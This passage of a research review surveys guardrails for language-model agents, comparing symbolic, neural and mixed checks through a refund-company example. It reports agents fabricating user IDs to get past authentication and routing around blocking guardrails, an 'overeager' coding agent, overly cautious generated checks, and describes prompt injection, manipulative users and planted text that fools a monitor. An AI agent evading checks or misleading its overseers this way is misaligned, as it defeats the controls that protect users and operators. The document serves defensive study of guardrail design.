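second formula:       LargePayment → Approved
```

The formulas match, but both permit an approval that arrives after the payment. In the Texas experiments, a separate language model compared the original rules with the English versions and detected a change in meaning in about 16% of the rules that passed the solver's check, compared with 29% of those that failed. These figures are rough because the model is unreliable on legal text, but they suggest that matching formulas are useful evidence of a faithful translation and well short of a guarantee.

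The rules whose translations still failed after attempted repair often had exceptions, nested conditions, or limits that depend on something else, such as "over $500, or over $200 for new customers." Amrollahi and colleagues also translated each rule separately, although a statute may define its terms in another section. They advise having an expert in formal methods review even the translations that pass before using them in safety-critical systems.

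### Why a consistent rule can be wrong

A set of rules is consistent if at least one possible situation satisfies all of them. If someone writes $5,000 instead of $500, the refund policy stays consistent, because a company that pays no refunds complies with either version.

The solver also doesn't use the meanings of the terms. It would reach the same verdict if the company replaced "Payout" with "P" and "Approved" with "Q" throughout. The verdict therefore can't depend on whether "Approved" means a decision by the approver or a customer's claim that someone approved the refund. To find a mix-up between the two, someone has to compare the rule with something outside the logic, such as the original sentence, a test case or what the policy writer intended.

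Consistency checks are still useful for finding conflicting rules. A solver can also reveal some ambiguities by returning several answers. In *Policy-as-Logic for Robust Reasoning over Rules* (Nair, Lipka and Daly, 2026), this happened for 94 of 300 questions about airline baggage fees. The airline's policy didn't specify which of a passenger's bags was free, and the choice changed the fee. The researchers set the solver to choose the cheapest option. But if the translator has already chosen one reading of "over $500", the solver receives only that formula and can't reveal that the policy was ambiguous.

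Sometimes the policy document itself is incomplete, and a faithful translation reproduces its gaps. *interwhen* translated the policy of a simulated telecom company, which allowed an agent to add "at most" 2 GB of data to a customer's plan, while the tests required exactly 2 GB. Recorded runs revealed the mismatch. With added rules based on those runs, the small model tested completed 71% of its tasks, compared with 42% under rules from the document alone.

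### An 88-rule policy in Cedar

In *Autoformalization of Agent Instructions into Policy-as-Code* (June 2026), Mondl, Maisel and Brock tested automatic translation on an agent that reads and edits medical records. Policy-as-code means writing a policy in a language that a computer can execute, in this case Amazon's Cedar. Hong and colleagues had created the source, a synthetic policy of 88 rules, for a benchmark called MedAgentBench, and had written guardrails by hand for 23 of the rules.

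In the new system, Gemini 3 Pro receives the agent's instructions, its tool descriptions and the policy, and writes Cedar rules. Cedar's tools check the syntax and look for contradictions and rules that have no effect. A second language model then judges whether the rules match the text, and the first model revises them. Mondl and colleagues also had Claude Opus 4.7 copy constraints from Hong and colleagues' server code, because the policy text didn't contain them.

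Mondl and colleagues applied the finished Cedar rules to recorded runs of the agent. The rules would have blocked 30% to 58% of the runs on ordinary tasks, depending on the agent's tools and guardrails, and 72% to 86% of the runs with manipulative prompts. Even among ordinary runs that had complied with all 23 handwritten guardrails, the rules would have blocked 56%. The researchers conclude that their translation covers much more of the policy than the handwritten guardrails do.

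This is weak evidence of a good translation, because a rule that banned every change would have scored at least as well. On ordinary tasks, the Cedar rules blocked 94% to 100% of the runs in which the agent tried to change a record. The two rules that fired most often required the user's confirmation before any change. The source policy asks for confirmation, so these blocks may well be correct. The researchers measured how often the rules blocked something, but not how many of the 88 requirements were translated correctly. Among the rules that blocked at least one call, 15 came from the policy text and 14 from the server code.

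The published rules show how a coherent rule can fail to do what it was written for. One requires agents to use patient data only for patient care. An earlier version listed forbidden purposes, so an agent could get around it by giving an unlisted one, such as "audit". The final version accepts only "patient care". Another rule blocks searches that don't specify a patient by looking for the text `"patient_id":null` in the tool call. It wouldn't catch a call that left the field out, unless other software always fills it in.

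Cedar also keeps no record of earlier calls, so separate code has to decide whether the user has confirmed a change and pass the answer to Cedar as true or false. A reviewer who reads only the Cedar rules will therefore miss much of what "confirmed" means.

### Fixing the target first

Vatsa, Shome and colleagues (2026), in *AUTOCEDAR*, address the problem of a policy that scores well by blocking everything. Before a language model writes the policy, their system works out which requests the policy must allow, called floors, and the most it may allow, called ceilings. For the refund company, with the limit read per order, these could be:

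```
floor:     every refund that keeps the order's total at or below $500
floor:     every refund with prior approval
ceiling:   only refunds covered by one of the two floors
```

A policy that blocked every refund would break both floors, and one that ignored approvals would break the ceiling. Cedar's analysis tools check every possible request rather than a sample. If the policy fails, they return an example, such as an unapproved refund of $800 that the policy allows. The language model then revises the policy, but it can't change the floors or ceilings.

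The floors and ceilings come from small conditions, each based on a sentence in the document. A reviewer (a person or another language model) sees each condition in plain English beside its source sentence. If the document doesn't settle whether a list of permitted cases is meant to be complete, the system also prompts for an answer.

Vatsa and colleagues tested the system on 200 requirements that each had a correct reference policy. It produced an equivalent policy for 178, compared with 132 when the same model wrote the policy directly. The requirements were more explicit than real documents usually are, because a language model had written them from structured specifications.

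The system finished 197 policies, and the 19 that were wrong all satisfied their own floors and ceilings. The mistakes were in the floors and ceilings, and in 17 of the 19 cases these required the policy to allow something that the reference policy denied. To show how this can happen, Vatsa and colleagues describe a musician who lets "band members" download an unreleased album. If the translator makes "band member" a job title, members of any band can download it. No later check can find the mistake, because every check uses the same definition. The reviewer has to notice it when approving the vocabulary, and Vatsa and colleagues have not yet evaluated how well human reviewers do this.

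### Testing a rule by breaking it

In *PolicyGuard*, Malik, Singh and Azad (2026) test each translated rule on an example that should violate it. Their system checks non-disclosure agreements against a company's preferred terms. For each rule, they rewrite an acceptable passage so that it breaks the rule, and a person confirms that it does. If the system misses the violation, a language model repairs the rule or the questions used to gather facts for it.

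The refund company could do the same with a log that contains two unapproved payments of $300 on one order. The per-payment formula would raise no alarm, so the test would expose the wrong reading. But this only works if the person writing the test thinks of split payments. The company would also need tests with acceptable payments, because a rule that always raised an alarm would pass every test whose log breaks the policy.

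### Objective and subjective policies

In August 2026, Nair and colleagues compared two ways of answering questions about a written policy. In the usual method, a language model reads the policy and answers the question directly. In "policy-as-logic", Claude Opus 4.7 first translates the policy into an answer set program. For each question, a smaller model that never reads the policy extracts the relevant facts, such as the weight of a bag, and a solver applies the rules to them.

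They tested four open models. The ranges give the lowest and highest accuracy among them:

| Task | Policy in the prompt | Policy-as-logic |
|---|---|---|
| Airline baggage fees | 1–38% | 61–100% |
| Income tax | 0–10% | 31% |
| Basketball salary rules | 12–39% | 36–50% |
| Workplace conduct | 95–96% | 93–97% |

The airline result is a large improvement. The logic version also held up when the researchers reworded the questions or added distractions, and it used about a tenth as many tokens. But some of the models tested are old, and a leading model from late 2026 would probably do much better with the policy in its prompt.

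All four models scored 31% on tax, although the largest has about 15 times as many parameters as the smallest. If poor fact extraction were the main problem, the larger models should have done better. The more likely cause is a flawed translation in the program they all shared. Nair and colleagues acknowledge that some of the translated policies have gaps, and a solver applying an incomplete tax code will give the same wrong answers every time.

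Adding logic did not consistently improve accuracy on the workplace policy, which includes rules such as a ban on working under the influence of drugs or alcohol. Once a model has decided whether an employee's behaviour fits that description, there is almost nothing left for the solver to deduce. Nair and colleagues attribute the limited benefit on subjective policies to errors in fact extraction. The models also answered correctly about 95% of the time without logic, which left little room for improvement.

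### Words that need judgement

Suppose the refund company adds that it will pay only if the customer's explanation is "reasonable". A translator can write a predicate called Reasonable, but the logic doesn't provide a way to decide when it is true. The word "harmful" raises the same problem in a policy about what agents may send to customers.

The company could replace the word with measurable conditions, such as a photograph of the damage and a claim within 30 days. A program could then decide every case, but it would refuse a customer who missed the deadline because they spent six weeks in hospital, and pay a fraudster who found a suitable photograph online. The company may still prefer a predictable rule, but it should recognise that it has changed its policy.

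Vague instructions can also make translated rules too strict. One benchmark used to test *interwhen* includes an instruction not to call tools before having the necessary information. The generated checks applied a cautious standard for what was necessary, so agents behaved more safely but were less helpful on tasks they could have completed safely. Mondl and colleagues left such requirements out of their Cedar rules. Four of the eight sections of their medical policy have no rules because they cover things like how the agent presents itself and explains its clinical reasoning.

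A common reply is that a company can send the vague term to a person or a model and keep everything else formal:

```
Allow(a) :- Refund(a), WithinLimitOrApproved(a), Reasonable(a).
```

A manager or a language model then decides only whether Reasonable holds. Palumbo and colleagues' version of Datalog lets rule writers call a trained classifier for this kind of decision.

PolicyGuard applies the same idea to contracts. Its language model answers small yes-or-no questions, such as whether a clause covers spoken disclosures, and a solver combines the answers. Malik and colleagues tested it on 475 decisions that the company's legal team had checked. With GPT-4.1, PolicyGuard was right in 93% of cases, compared with 76% when the same model judged compliance directly. Most clauses were acceptable, so a program that approved everything would have been right in 86.5% of cases. A better measure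 is the F1 score for finding violations, which accounts for both missed violations and false alarms. PolicyGuard scored 74 out of 100, and the best prompting method scored 43. PolicyGuard also gave the same answer in all ten runs for 97% of the decisions.

How much protection remains depends on how the rule combines the vague term with its other conditions. In the refund rule above, a customer who fools the model with an invented story still can't get $800 without approval, because the rule requires both conditions. If the company wrote "approval *or* a reasonable explanation", the same story would be enough to release the money. Asking a person to judge every explanation would avoid relying on the model, but it would remove much of the reason for using agents. The company could instead let the model judge small claims and send larger ones to the manager who already has to approve them.

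## Symbolic, neural and mixed guardrails compared

The refund company could use a language model in its check to decide whether a payment looks acceptable, to turn the written policy into code, or to read the conversation and find out whether the approver agreed. It could also keep models out of the check. Each arrangement lets different mistakes through, and the usual labels can hide this. For example, *Building Guardrails for Large Language Models* (2024) classes NVIDIA's toolkit NeMo Guardrails as neural-symbolic, while Hong and colleagues class it as neural because it uses models as judges.

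### The model judges the action

In the simplest design, a second language model reads the proposed action and answers yes or no. According to Nair and colleagues, the dominant approach is to put the policy in a model's prompt. NVIDIA's *LLM Self-Check*, part of the NeMo Guardrails documentation, gives sample prompts, such as one that asks whether a message is off-topic for a billing bot. A prompt for refunds would give the second model the policy, the conversation and the proposed payment, and ask whether to block the payment. NVIDIA warns that the result depends strongly on how well the model follows the prompt.

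The company can guarantee that every payment goes through the judge and that a "yes" blocks the payment, but not that the judge's answer is right. The judge may pass an unapproved $800 refund or block a legitimate $80 one, and a customer can write text meant to mislead it.

NeMo Guardrails also lets developers write explicit rules for conversations in a language called Colang. When a message arrives, a model labels the user's intention, and the software looks for a rule with that label. If it finds one, the rule determines the next step. Otherwise the model chooses. If a customer writes "just reverse the charge" and the model doesn't label this as a refund request, the company's refund rule won't apply.

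In *NeMo Guardrails*, Rebedea, Dinu and colleagues (2023) tested the toolkit's judges with GPT-3.5 Turbo. Without the judges, 93% of harmful requests were blocked. Using them to check both the user's request and the answer raised this to close to 99%, but also blocked 2% of helpful requests. They advise developers not to use the toolkit as their only protection, especially for safety.

### The model writes the check

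GuardAgent has a language model write a new program for every check. The model reads the safety rules and the agent's log, drafts a plan, and turns the plan into Python code using ready-made functions and worked examples. GuardAgent then runs the code and blocks the action if the code reports a violation.

Xiang, Zheng and colleagues (2024), in *GuardAgent*, tested this on a hospital agent and a web agent. The hospital rules state which databases physicians, nurses and administrators may see. The web agent has six rules, such as a ban on hotel bookings by anyone under 18. These are the results with GPT-4, where "right reason" means that the guardrail blocked a violation and correctly identified the forbidden data or the broken rule:

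| Method | Hospital: right verdict | Hospital: right reason | Web: right verdict | Web: right reason |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rules in the agent's own prompt | 81.0% | 50.0% | 77.5% | 58.0% |
| Separate model as judge | 97.5% | 67.9% | 82.5% | 65.0% |
| GuardAgent | 98.7% | 97.5% | 90.0% | 80.0% |

On the hospital rules, the judge was almost as accurate as GuardAgent but much worse at giving the reason. In one case, a nurse asked for medication and diagnosis records. Nurses may not see diagnoses, but the judge added the diagnosis database to the list of databases nurses can access. GuardAgent's code checked the request against the actual list.

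Putting the rules in the hospital agent's own prompt reduced its accuracy on questions its users were entitled to ask from 100% to 3.2%.

GuardAgent still missed 20% of the violations on the web tasks. The code runs exactly as written, but the model that writes it can fail to recognize that a rule applies. In some of these cases, the model didn't connect a long, detailed request with the rule about films, music and videos. The model can also make a mistake each time it writes a new program, and nobody reviews the program before it runs.

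VeriGuard avoids this by having the model write the code once, before the agent starts work. Miculicich, Parmar and colleagues (2025), in *VeriGuard*, describe the process. A language model turns the policy into a Python function and a contract that the function must satisfy. The system asks the user about ambiguities, or picks the most plausible reading if no user is available. It then runs automatically generated tests, and a program called Nagini tries to prove that the function meets the contract. For the refund rule, the contract could be:

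```
before:  amount is a number; approved is true or false
run:     allow = check_refund(amount, approved)
after:   if allow is true and amount > 500, then approved is true
```

A proof covers every possible amount, not just the ones someone tests. If the proof fails, the model receives the error and revises the code. But the model also writes the contract, and if it puts $5,000 in both the code and the contract, the proof will succeed. Miculicich and colleagues acknowledge that the user has to check the contract by hand. While the agent works, a separate language model call extracts `amount` and `approved` from the agent's text, so a misread approval can also get through.

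They tested VeriGuard on Agent Security Bench, one of the benchmarks used for SecureGARD. Each cell gives the percentage of attacks that succeeded, then the percentage of tasks completed under attack:

| Guardrail | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Claude Sonnet 4 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 52.1 / 56.7 | 49.9 / 89.0 |
| Model as judge | 0.0 / 51.5 | 0.0 / 68.3 |
| VeriGuard | 0.0 / 67.3 | 0.0 / 85.1 |

The judge also stopped every attack, so VeriGuard's advantage here was that agents completed more tasks. The experiment gives little evidence that the proofs helped. When VeriGuard's stages were added one at a time, attack success reached zero before the formal verification stage. Proofs are most useful against rare errors that tests miss, and this benchmark may not contain any.

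Results depended heavily on how the software responded to a violation. With Gemini 2.5 Flash, ending the task stopped all attacks but left no tasks completed. Silently stopping the offending tool call raised completion to 44.6%. Telling the agent which rule it had broken and asking for a new plan raised completion to 62.1%, but 11.9% of attacks succeeded because nothing forced the agent to comply. Stopping the call and also giving the agent this feedback raised completion to 63.3%, with no successful attacks.

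*PolicyLLM* describes a similar approach for model-generated text. It compiles a written policy into decision graphs, validates them with the Z3 solver, and applies them to each output. It records every decision in a log designed to reveal tampering, which would help an auditor trace a bad decision but not prevent it. On a benchmark of policy compliance, it had the highest recall (0.72) and precision (0.77) of ten methods, but it still missed more than a quarter of what it should have found.

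### The model supplies the facts

Other systems fix the rules in advance and use a model to determine whether the rules' conditions hold. The solver-based checker from Winston and colleagues and the contract reviewer PolicyGuard, from Malik and colleagues, both work this way.

*SCOPE* (Mazza and Levi, 2026) turns a policy into a program that combines narrow questions for small models with ordinary code. At the refund company, a small model could answer "Did the customer report damage?", while code could read the amount from the tool call and combine the results. SCOPE searches for conversations in which the program departs from the policy and uses them to improve the program and its training data. It had the highest average accuracy of the methods compared. Programs tuned with the weakest model also worked with other models, so a company could switch models without retuning.

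This design guarantees that the verdict follows from the rules and the recorded facts. The verdict can still be wrong if a recorded fact is false, and the chance of a false fact grows with the number of questions. If a rule depends on five answers, each right 98% of the time, and the errors are independent, all five will be right about 90% of the time (0.98⁵ ≈ 0.90). But a wrong answer doesn't always change the verdict, because the rule's other conditions may still block the payment. An auditor can also see which answer was wrong, which is harder when one judge gives only an overall verdict.

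### The model stays out of the check

Code can check the refund rule against the tool call and the log, so the check needs no model. If the rule, the records and the code are correct, no payment that breaks the rule can pass the check, whatever the agent outputs. If a model helped write the rule, the rule may still contain the errors described for translated policies.

*Soteria* applies the same idea to a whole plan. A language model writes the plan, and the automated verifier Dafny checks it before the agent carries it out. At each step, the system keeps a formula for everything that could be true at that point, based on what each tool is specified to return. It checks that the plan follows the policy and can always continue towards an end state. A refund plan with a branch that paid the customer after the approver refused would fail the check before any money moved.

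Nguyen's *VerAct* compares a symbolic check with two alternatives that rely on a model. The tests cover 28,080 runs with four language models, with constraints such as medication limits, financial thresholds and steps that must come first. Agents with the symbolic check succeeded in 80.1% of runs and broke no constraints, while agents with guardrails that generate code succeeded in 15.4%. Having the models verify their own actions lowered performance by 41%, mainly because of confusion about time (62.9%) and arithmetic errors (33.5%).

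Those weaknesses matter for refunds because applying the $500 limit requires a judge to add up earlier payments and work out whether the approval came first. A short program does both reliably. But the result for generated code is hard to reconcile with GuardAgent's 98.7% on the hospital rules. One likely reason is that the hospital task mostly requires looking up names on a list, which is easier to program than a running total or a sequence of steps. GuardAgent also had suitable functions and examples to work from. A symbolic check starts from constraints that someone has already written, so some of the gap may come from the difficulty of writing a rule rather than applying it.

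### How many rules code can enforce

The value of a purely symbolic check depends on how many real rules it can handle. Hong and colleagues looked for evidence in benchmarks for agent safety and security. They searched for papers published up to March 2026 and narrowed 553 candidates to 80 benchmarks.

Of these benchmarks, 49 give the agent no safety or security rules and 19 give only broad goals, such as refusing "anything unsafe" without defining it. Together these two groups make up 85% of the total. Only seven contain rules that someone could verify, and five were unclear. In AgentHarm, for example, the agent is supposed to refuse to forge a passport but is never told that safety takes priority over the user's request. In CRMArena-Pro, two nearly identical questions ask whether a sales lead qualifies. The agent is supposed to answer one and reject the other as a breach of privacy, but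 no consistent rule fits both.

Such benchmarks give a symbolic guardrail nothing to enforce, though a neural judge can still get a score on them. Research that relies on these benchmarks may therefore underrate symbolic methods.

Hong and colleagues then examined three policies rule by rule. Two came from existing benchmarks, τ²-bench's airline tasks and CAR-bench, which tests a voice assistant for cars. The third was the synthetic medical policy that Mondl and colleagues later translated into Cedar. After setting aside sentences that weren't rules for the agent, they judged whether code could enforce each one:

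| Policy | Rules that code can enforce | Share of these that need only a check on the tool call |
|---|---|---|
| τ²-bench, airline | 42 of 51 | 81% |
| CAR-bench | 17 of 18 | 65% |
| MedAgentBench | 34 of 57 | 47% |

Code could enforce 93 of the 126 rules, or 74%. A typical check on a tool call confirms that a ticket belongs to the customer before the agent cancels it. Other measures include fixed output formats, hard-coded requests for confirmation, and prewritten messages. These simple methods covered 95% of the enforceable rules. The other five, all medical, needed temporal logic or information-flow tracking.

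A company may therefore get most of the benefit of the more elaborate systems from ordinary programming. But each of the three policies governs one assistant serving one user, so they provide little evidence about rules for groups of agents, such as a shared budget. And language models wrote the medical policy, so a hospital's actual rules might divide differently.

In the last part of the study, Hong and colleagues ran agents with and without these checks. In both cases the policy was in the agent's prompt. On the medical tasks, they could implement 23 of the 34 enforceable rules. The second column counts runs that broke at least one of the rules that the code could check:

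| Tasks and model | Runs with a violation, no guardrail | Task success, without → with guardrail |
|---|---|---|
| τ²-bench airline, GPT-4o | 52% | 36% → 48% |
| τ²-bench airline, GPT-5 | 20% | 68% → 70% |
| CAR-bench, GPT-5 | 21% | 59% → 72% |
| MedAgentBench, GPT-5 | 23% | 59% → 67% |
| MedAgentBench with manipulative users, GPT-5 | 62% | Not measured |

With the guardrails, violations fell to zero because the code rejects every call that breaks one of its rules. Task success didn't fall. The increases on CAR-bench and MedAgentBench were statistically significant, but those on the airline tasks were not. Hong and colleagues suggest that when a guardrail refuses a call and gives a reason, the agent can try again instead of finishing with the wrong result.

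The airline guardrail's modified cancellation tool gets the user's ID from the agent and compares it with the ticket owner's. This weakens the guarantee, because an agent that copied the owner's ID from the ticket record would pass the check even if it was talking to someone else. Taking the ID from the customer's login would be safer.

Dantas and colleagues describe such behaviour in a study on τ-bench, where agents made up user IDs to get past authentication and found other unsafe routes when a guardrail blocked the direct one. The guardrails stopped up to 94% of unsafe actions, but in most settings agents completed fewer than 5% of tasks both safely and correctly. This is a single study, but it shows that Hong and colleagues' good results for task success may not carry over to other guardrails.

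### What better models change

On the airline tasks, moving from GPT-4o to GPT-5 cut the share of runs with a violation from 52% to 20%. Another 10% of GPT-5's runs were unclassified, so the true figure could be as high as 30%. The upgrade also raised task success from 36% to 68%, while adding guardrails to GPT-4o raised it only to 48%. Upgrading the model is therefore the better first step for a company that mainly wants more tasks completed. GPT-5 is now more than a year old, and current models probably break fewer rules.

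A low error rate is still different from a rule that the software enforces. Suppose a much better payer breaks the approval rule once in 10,000 refunds. A company that handles 5,000 refunds a day would expect about one violation every two days. The company might accept that loss, but a hospital could not accept leaks of its patient database at the same rate.

The average is also a poor guide to how often attacks succeed. An error that happens once in 10,000 ordinary conversations may happen nearly every time for a customer who has found the words that trigger it, and that customer can use them again. Even GPT-5 broke a rule in 62% of the medical runs with manipulative users.

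*Runtime Governance for AI Agents* (2026) describes the difference in terms of the paths an agent might take. An instruction in the prompt makes some paths less likely, but nothing stops the agent if it proposes a forbidden action anyway. The same is true if the agent decides when to call the checker, since a better model will skip the call less often but can still skip it.

Better models should also improve the parts of mixed guardrails that depend on them. They are likely to translate policies more accurately, misread fewer facts and make fewer of the arithmetic errors found in Nguyen's tests. A check that doesn't use a model won't become more accurate, and it will have fewer payments to block. But such checks take almost no time to run, so there is little reason to remove them.

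### The approaches side by side

The table includes classical agents, whose own reasoning uses logic and often an ontology. "Mixed design" covers guardrails in which a model writes the rules or supplies the facts.

| | Classical agent built on logic | Symbolic check around a language model | Mixed design | Neural judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guarantee | Can cover the agent's reasoning as well as its actions | Covers the actions it checks, if the rules and facts are right | Covers the deduction, but not rules or facts that a model got wrong | None about the verdict |
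| Range of rules | What the logic can express | Rules about data that the software records | Also conditions that a model can read from text | Anything people can describe in words |
| Set-up cost | High: people also write the agent's knowledge and plans | Low for checks on tool calls, higher for complex histories | Moderate: models draft, and people review and test | Low: a prompt and some test cases |
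| New situations | The agent may have no answer until someone adds rules | The agent can improvise, but the rules stay fixed | A model can interpret new wording, but fixed rules may not fit | The judge can use general knowledge, rightly or wrongly |
| Explanation | The beliefs, rules and plan behind an action | The rule and the facts behind the verdict | The same, though a model may have supplied a false fact | Generated text, which may not reflect the real cause |

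The classical agent has the strongest guarantee because people can inspect and verify its rules. But it couldn't read a customer's rambling complaint, which is why the refund company uses language models. The company's practical options are therefore in the other three columns.

The explanation is useful to the agent as well as to an auditor. *Grounding Generative Planners in Verifiable Logic* describes a logic-based verifier for robots that gives the planning model the reason its plan was unsafe, so the model can repair it. A neural judge can also give a reason, but if that reason is wrong or incomplete, the agent may fix the wrong thing. In GuardAgent's hospital tests, the GPT-4 judge blocked every violation but gave the full reason for only 67.9% of them.

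### Where a judge does better

Hong and colleagues found four kinds of rule that code probably can't enforce. The first concerns tone, such as a requirement that a medical assistant stay neutral. The second forbids the agent to make things up, and the third requires it to collect information in a set order during a conversation. The fourth depends on common sense. For example, the airline policy tells the agent not to offer compensation unless the customer explicitly asks for it, and applying that rule requires judging what counts as asking.

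As with a "reasonable" explanation, a company can replace such a rule with a cruder one that code can enforce. Hong and colleagues suggest blocking the compensation tools until the customer replies with exactly the word "compensation". But then a customer who writes "I'd like something for my trouble" would get nothing.

Intent is harder still, especially for agents with open-ended tasks. Deleting a folder may be fine if a programmer asked a coding agent to remove some old files, but it would be a serious mistake if the programmer had only asked why the project was running slowly. A rule about the command alone can't distinguish the two cases, whereas a judge can compare the command with the request. None of the 55 benchmarks for general-purpose agents in Hong and colleagues' review had a policy of verifiable rules for the agent as a whole, probably because nobody can list everything such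 an agent might do.

Anthropic uses neural judges for this purpose in Claude Code, its coding agent. In "auto mode", one classifier looks for injected instructions in what the agent reads, and another decides whether each action can go ahead without asking the user. Anthropic introduced the mode after cases where the model was "overeager" and did things users hadn't intended. *Auto mode for Claude Code* warns that the judge may allow a risky action when the user's intention is unclear or when it has too little information about the surroundings, and may block harmless ones. According to *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, auto mode has since become the default on the Pro, Max, Ultra and Team plans.

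Neural guardrails offer no guarantee, but they have done well in some tests. Dantas and colleagues report that LlamaFirewall, which Meta uses in production, cut the attack success rate on the AgentDojo benchmark by 90%, to 1.75%. Two of its three parts are model-based, and the third analyses code with fixed rules. A model acting as a judge can also outperform generated code, even on rules that are easy to express in code. On the web tasks from the GuardAgent paper, Miculicich and colleagues list an accuracy of 98.4% for AGrail, which builds up its own set of checks and has a model apply them, and 95.1% for VeriGuard, which generates code, with both using GPT-4o.

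Companies can combine types of guardrail. Anthropic's *Running auto mode in production* describes how the company Gusto gives its agents narrow permissions and sends their tool calls through a layer of other guards before auto mode judges them. *VReAct* (2026) reports a pilot of a similar arrangement, in which each check has a free deterministic test and an optional model judge. The deterministic tests made eight of the nine corrections. The pilot had only 47 runs on ten questions, so it shows little about how often a company would need the judge.

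At the refund company, code could first block any large payment without approval, and a judge could then check the remaining payments for suspicious stories. The judge should be able to stop a payment but not to allow one the code has blocked. If the judge holds up a legitimate refund, a person can release it.

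## What the guarantees leave out

Every guarantee described so far is conditional. For the refund company, it has this form:

```
every payment goes through the check
and the facts used in the check are true
and the rules express the company's policy
   →  no payment breaks the policy
```

A proof can establish that the three conditions imply the conclusion, but not that the conditions are true. If one of them is false, the proof is still valid, but it guarantees nothing about the company's payments.

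Moon and Varshney (2026) state such conditions unusually clearly in *Containment Verification*. They used the verifier Dafny on PocketFlow, a small framework for running agents. Their proof lets the language model choose any action of four fixed kinds, much as the refund model lets the payer propose anything. Whatever the language model chooses, the framework reads files only inside one folder, calls only approved tools, and takes no more than a set number of steps.

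Moon and Varshney name three ways in which the deployed system could still fail. The proof might fail, an effect might bypass the framework, or the policy might leave out something that people care about. Dafny detects the first by rejecting the proof, but it can't detect the other two. A flaw in the operating system could let an effect bypass the framework, for example, and one such flaw in Linux went unnoticed for nearly a decade. They therefore recommend running the verified framework inside a sandbox, which limits the damage if an effect bypasses the framework.

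PocketFlow's policy needs only the proposed action and the framework's own settings and counters. The refund rule also needs a record of what the approver did, so it depends much more on the second condition.

### Facts missing from the log

Kekatos and colleagues measured how well a formal monitor works with the records that existing security benchmarks provide. They replayed recorded runs through MonPoly, a monitor for metric first-order temporal logic, without running any agents. Each of their five general rules requires approval before one class of risky action: deleting things, switching off protections, committing money, sending data out, or operating devices and changing settings.

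The runs came from AgentDojo and from STAC, a benchmark in which each attack is a chain of calls that look innocent individually. The AgentDojo figures are for GPT-4o and count only attacks that had succeeded:

| Recorded runs | Attacks flagged | Harmless runs flagged |
|---|---|---|
| STAC | 71.8% | The benchmark has none |
| AgentDojo, all tasks | 70.1% | 29.3% |
| AgentDojo, banking | 97.4% | 79.2% |
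| AgentDojo, travel | 16.5% | 11.1% |

The banking results look excellent except in the last column, which shows that the monitor would have flagged 79.2% of harmless runs. That figure is imprecise because it comes from only about 25 runs, but a monitor that flags most ordinary requests is clearly not ready to block payments by itself. Kekatos and colleagues suggest using the general rules to pick out runs for human review. The figures measure how often the monitor would have flagged a run, not how many tasks would have failed, because a live agent might have obtained the missing approval.

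The false alarms come from the approvals that, as noted earlier, the recordings rarely include. The AgentDojo runs have none, so the condition "no earlier approval" is always true and drops out of the rule:

```
alarm  =  risky action and no earlier approval
       =  risky action and true
       =  risky action
```

The monitor then can't distinguish a theft from a legitimate transfer. It flags nearly everything in banking tasks because they involve many transfers, but it misses most of the attacks in travel tasks, where transfers are few and it flags little. A monitor also can't apply a rule such as "approved within the last 24 hours" to a log without timestamps.

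Kekatos and colleagues ran the STAC rules on four monitors, one of which has a machine-checked proof that its algorithm is correct. All four flagged the same 347 of the 483 chains, so a better monitor would not have helped.

The approvals are missing because of how researchers designed the benchmarks. An AgentDojo user gives one instruction at the start and has no chance to approve anything later. STAC has conversations, but only 3 of its 483 chains contain an approval before the harmful step. In τ-bench, where a simulated customer takes part throughout, 52.5% of 1,980 recorded runs contain explicit permission before the agent changes a record. The refund company can avoid the problem if it logs each approval with its order, amount and time.

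Richer records make the rules more precise. For banking, Kekatos and colleagues wrote a rule that flags a transfer only if the recipient doesn't already appear in the account data. Compared with the general rule about money, it cut false alarms from 44% to 24% of harmless runs, but it also lowered detection of successful attacks from 79.2% to 70%.

But the new rule relies on the history, which attackers may be able to tamper with, because an agent's log contains emails and web pages as well as the company's own records. Kekatos and colleagues found that planted text could make the monitor treat an attacker's account as a known one in most of the cases it would otherwise have flagged. Their remedy ties each piece of data to its source, so that an account counts as known only if it came from a lookup the agent actually made. This stopped every tampering attempt they tested without reducing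 detection, but it wouldn't help if the attacker controlled the system that answers the lookup.

The weak and strong versions of the rule gave identical results on untampered runs, so a company that tested only with ordinary transactions could not tell which version it had.

Facts can also be wrong because software misinterprets the log. An early version of the study's software treated the letters "ack", as in "acknowledge", as a sign of approval, so it matched the names of unrelated Slack tools. It also misread some tools that only look things up. After the researchers corrected both errors without changing the temporal formulas, detection on AgentDojo rose from 61.6% to 70.1%.

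### Actions the model doesn't describe

Suppose the payer also has a tool for updating a customer's bank details. The ontology correctly classifies this as an account update, and no payment rule applies to it. An attacker tricks the payer into changing the details of a customer who has a genuine complaint. The approver then approves an $800 refund for that customer, and the money goes to the attacker.

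Every fact in the check was true. The order existed, the amount was right, and the approver had approved it. But the ontology didn't connect a change of bank details with the destination of later payments. The company could add a rule that a change of bank details cancels any existing approval, but someone first has to think of it. A tool may have other effects that nobody wrote into the ontology.

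The problem is worse for general-purpose agents. A coding agent often has a tool that runs any command on a computer, and a command can delete files, send email or make a payment. "Run a command" therefore has no fixed set of effects for a rule to refer to. Software can inspect the text of the command, but the command may start a second program whose contents the inspection does not cover.

Moon and Varshney point out that if a framework offers such a tool, the framework's guarantee is only as strong as the limits on that tool. They recommend a narrow list of possible actions, since an agent can't take an action it has no way to request. This restriction would hardly affect the refund company, whose payer needs only a few tools, but it would make a programmer's assistant much less useful.

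In *Safeguarded AI*, the founding document of a British research programme, Dalrymple (2024) also doubts that people can write a fixed ontology of the world by hand. Dalrymple proposes a "meta-ontology", a common mathematical language in which experts and AI systems can build a separate model for each application. Such a language would make missing concepts easier to add once someone noticed them.

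When an action fits none of the known classes, a guardrail must either block it or allow it. The monitor in the replay study allows it. In 136 of the STAC chains, the final step was outside the five classes, for example an edit to a spam filter or a calendar. Blocking all unknown actions would have stopped these attacks, but it would also block every legitimate calendar change. SecureGARD's losses on unfamiliar tools suggest that such caution can have serious drawbacks.

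The company could refer unknown actions to a person, though a person who sees hundreds of them a day will probably start approving them without reading them. It could also limit what an unknown action can reach. If a new tool runs without the payment credentials, it can't use them to send money. The limit works even if nobody understands the tool, but it doesn't protect anything the tool can still access.

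### Harm that breaks no rule

Suppose a fraudster opens 40 customer accounts and claims $450 on each for a parcel that supposedly never arrived. The payer sends $18,000 in total, with no payment over the $500 limit. A running total would have caught the two payers who split one refund, but totals per order or per customer wouldn't catch this fraud because each payment belongs to a different order and a different customer. Once the company notices the pattern, it can add a rule about shared addresses or a daily cap, though the next fraudster may find something else that the rules don't count.

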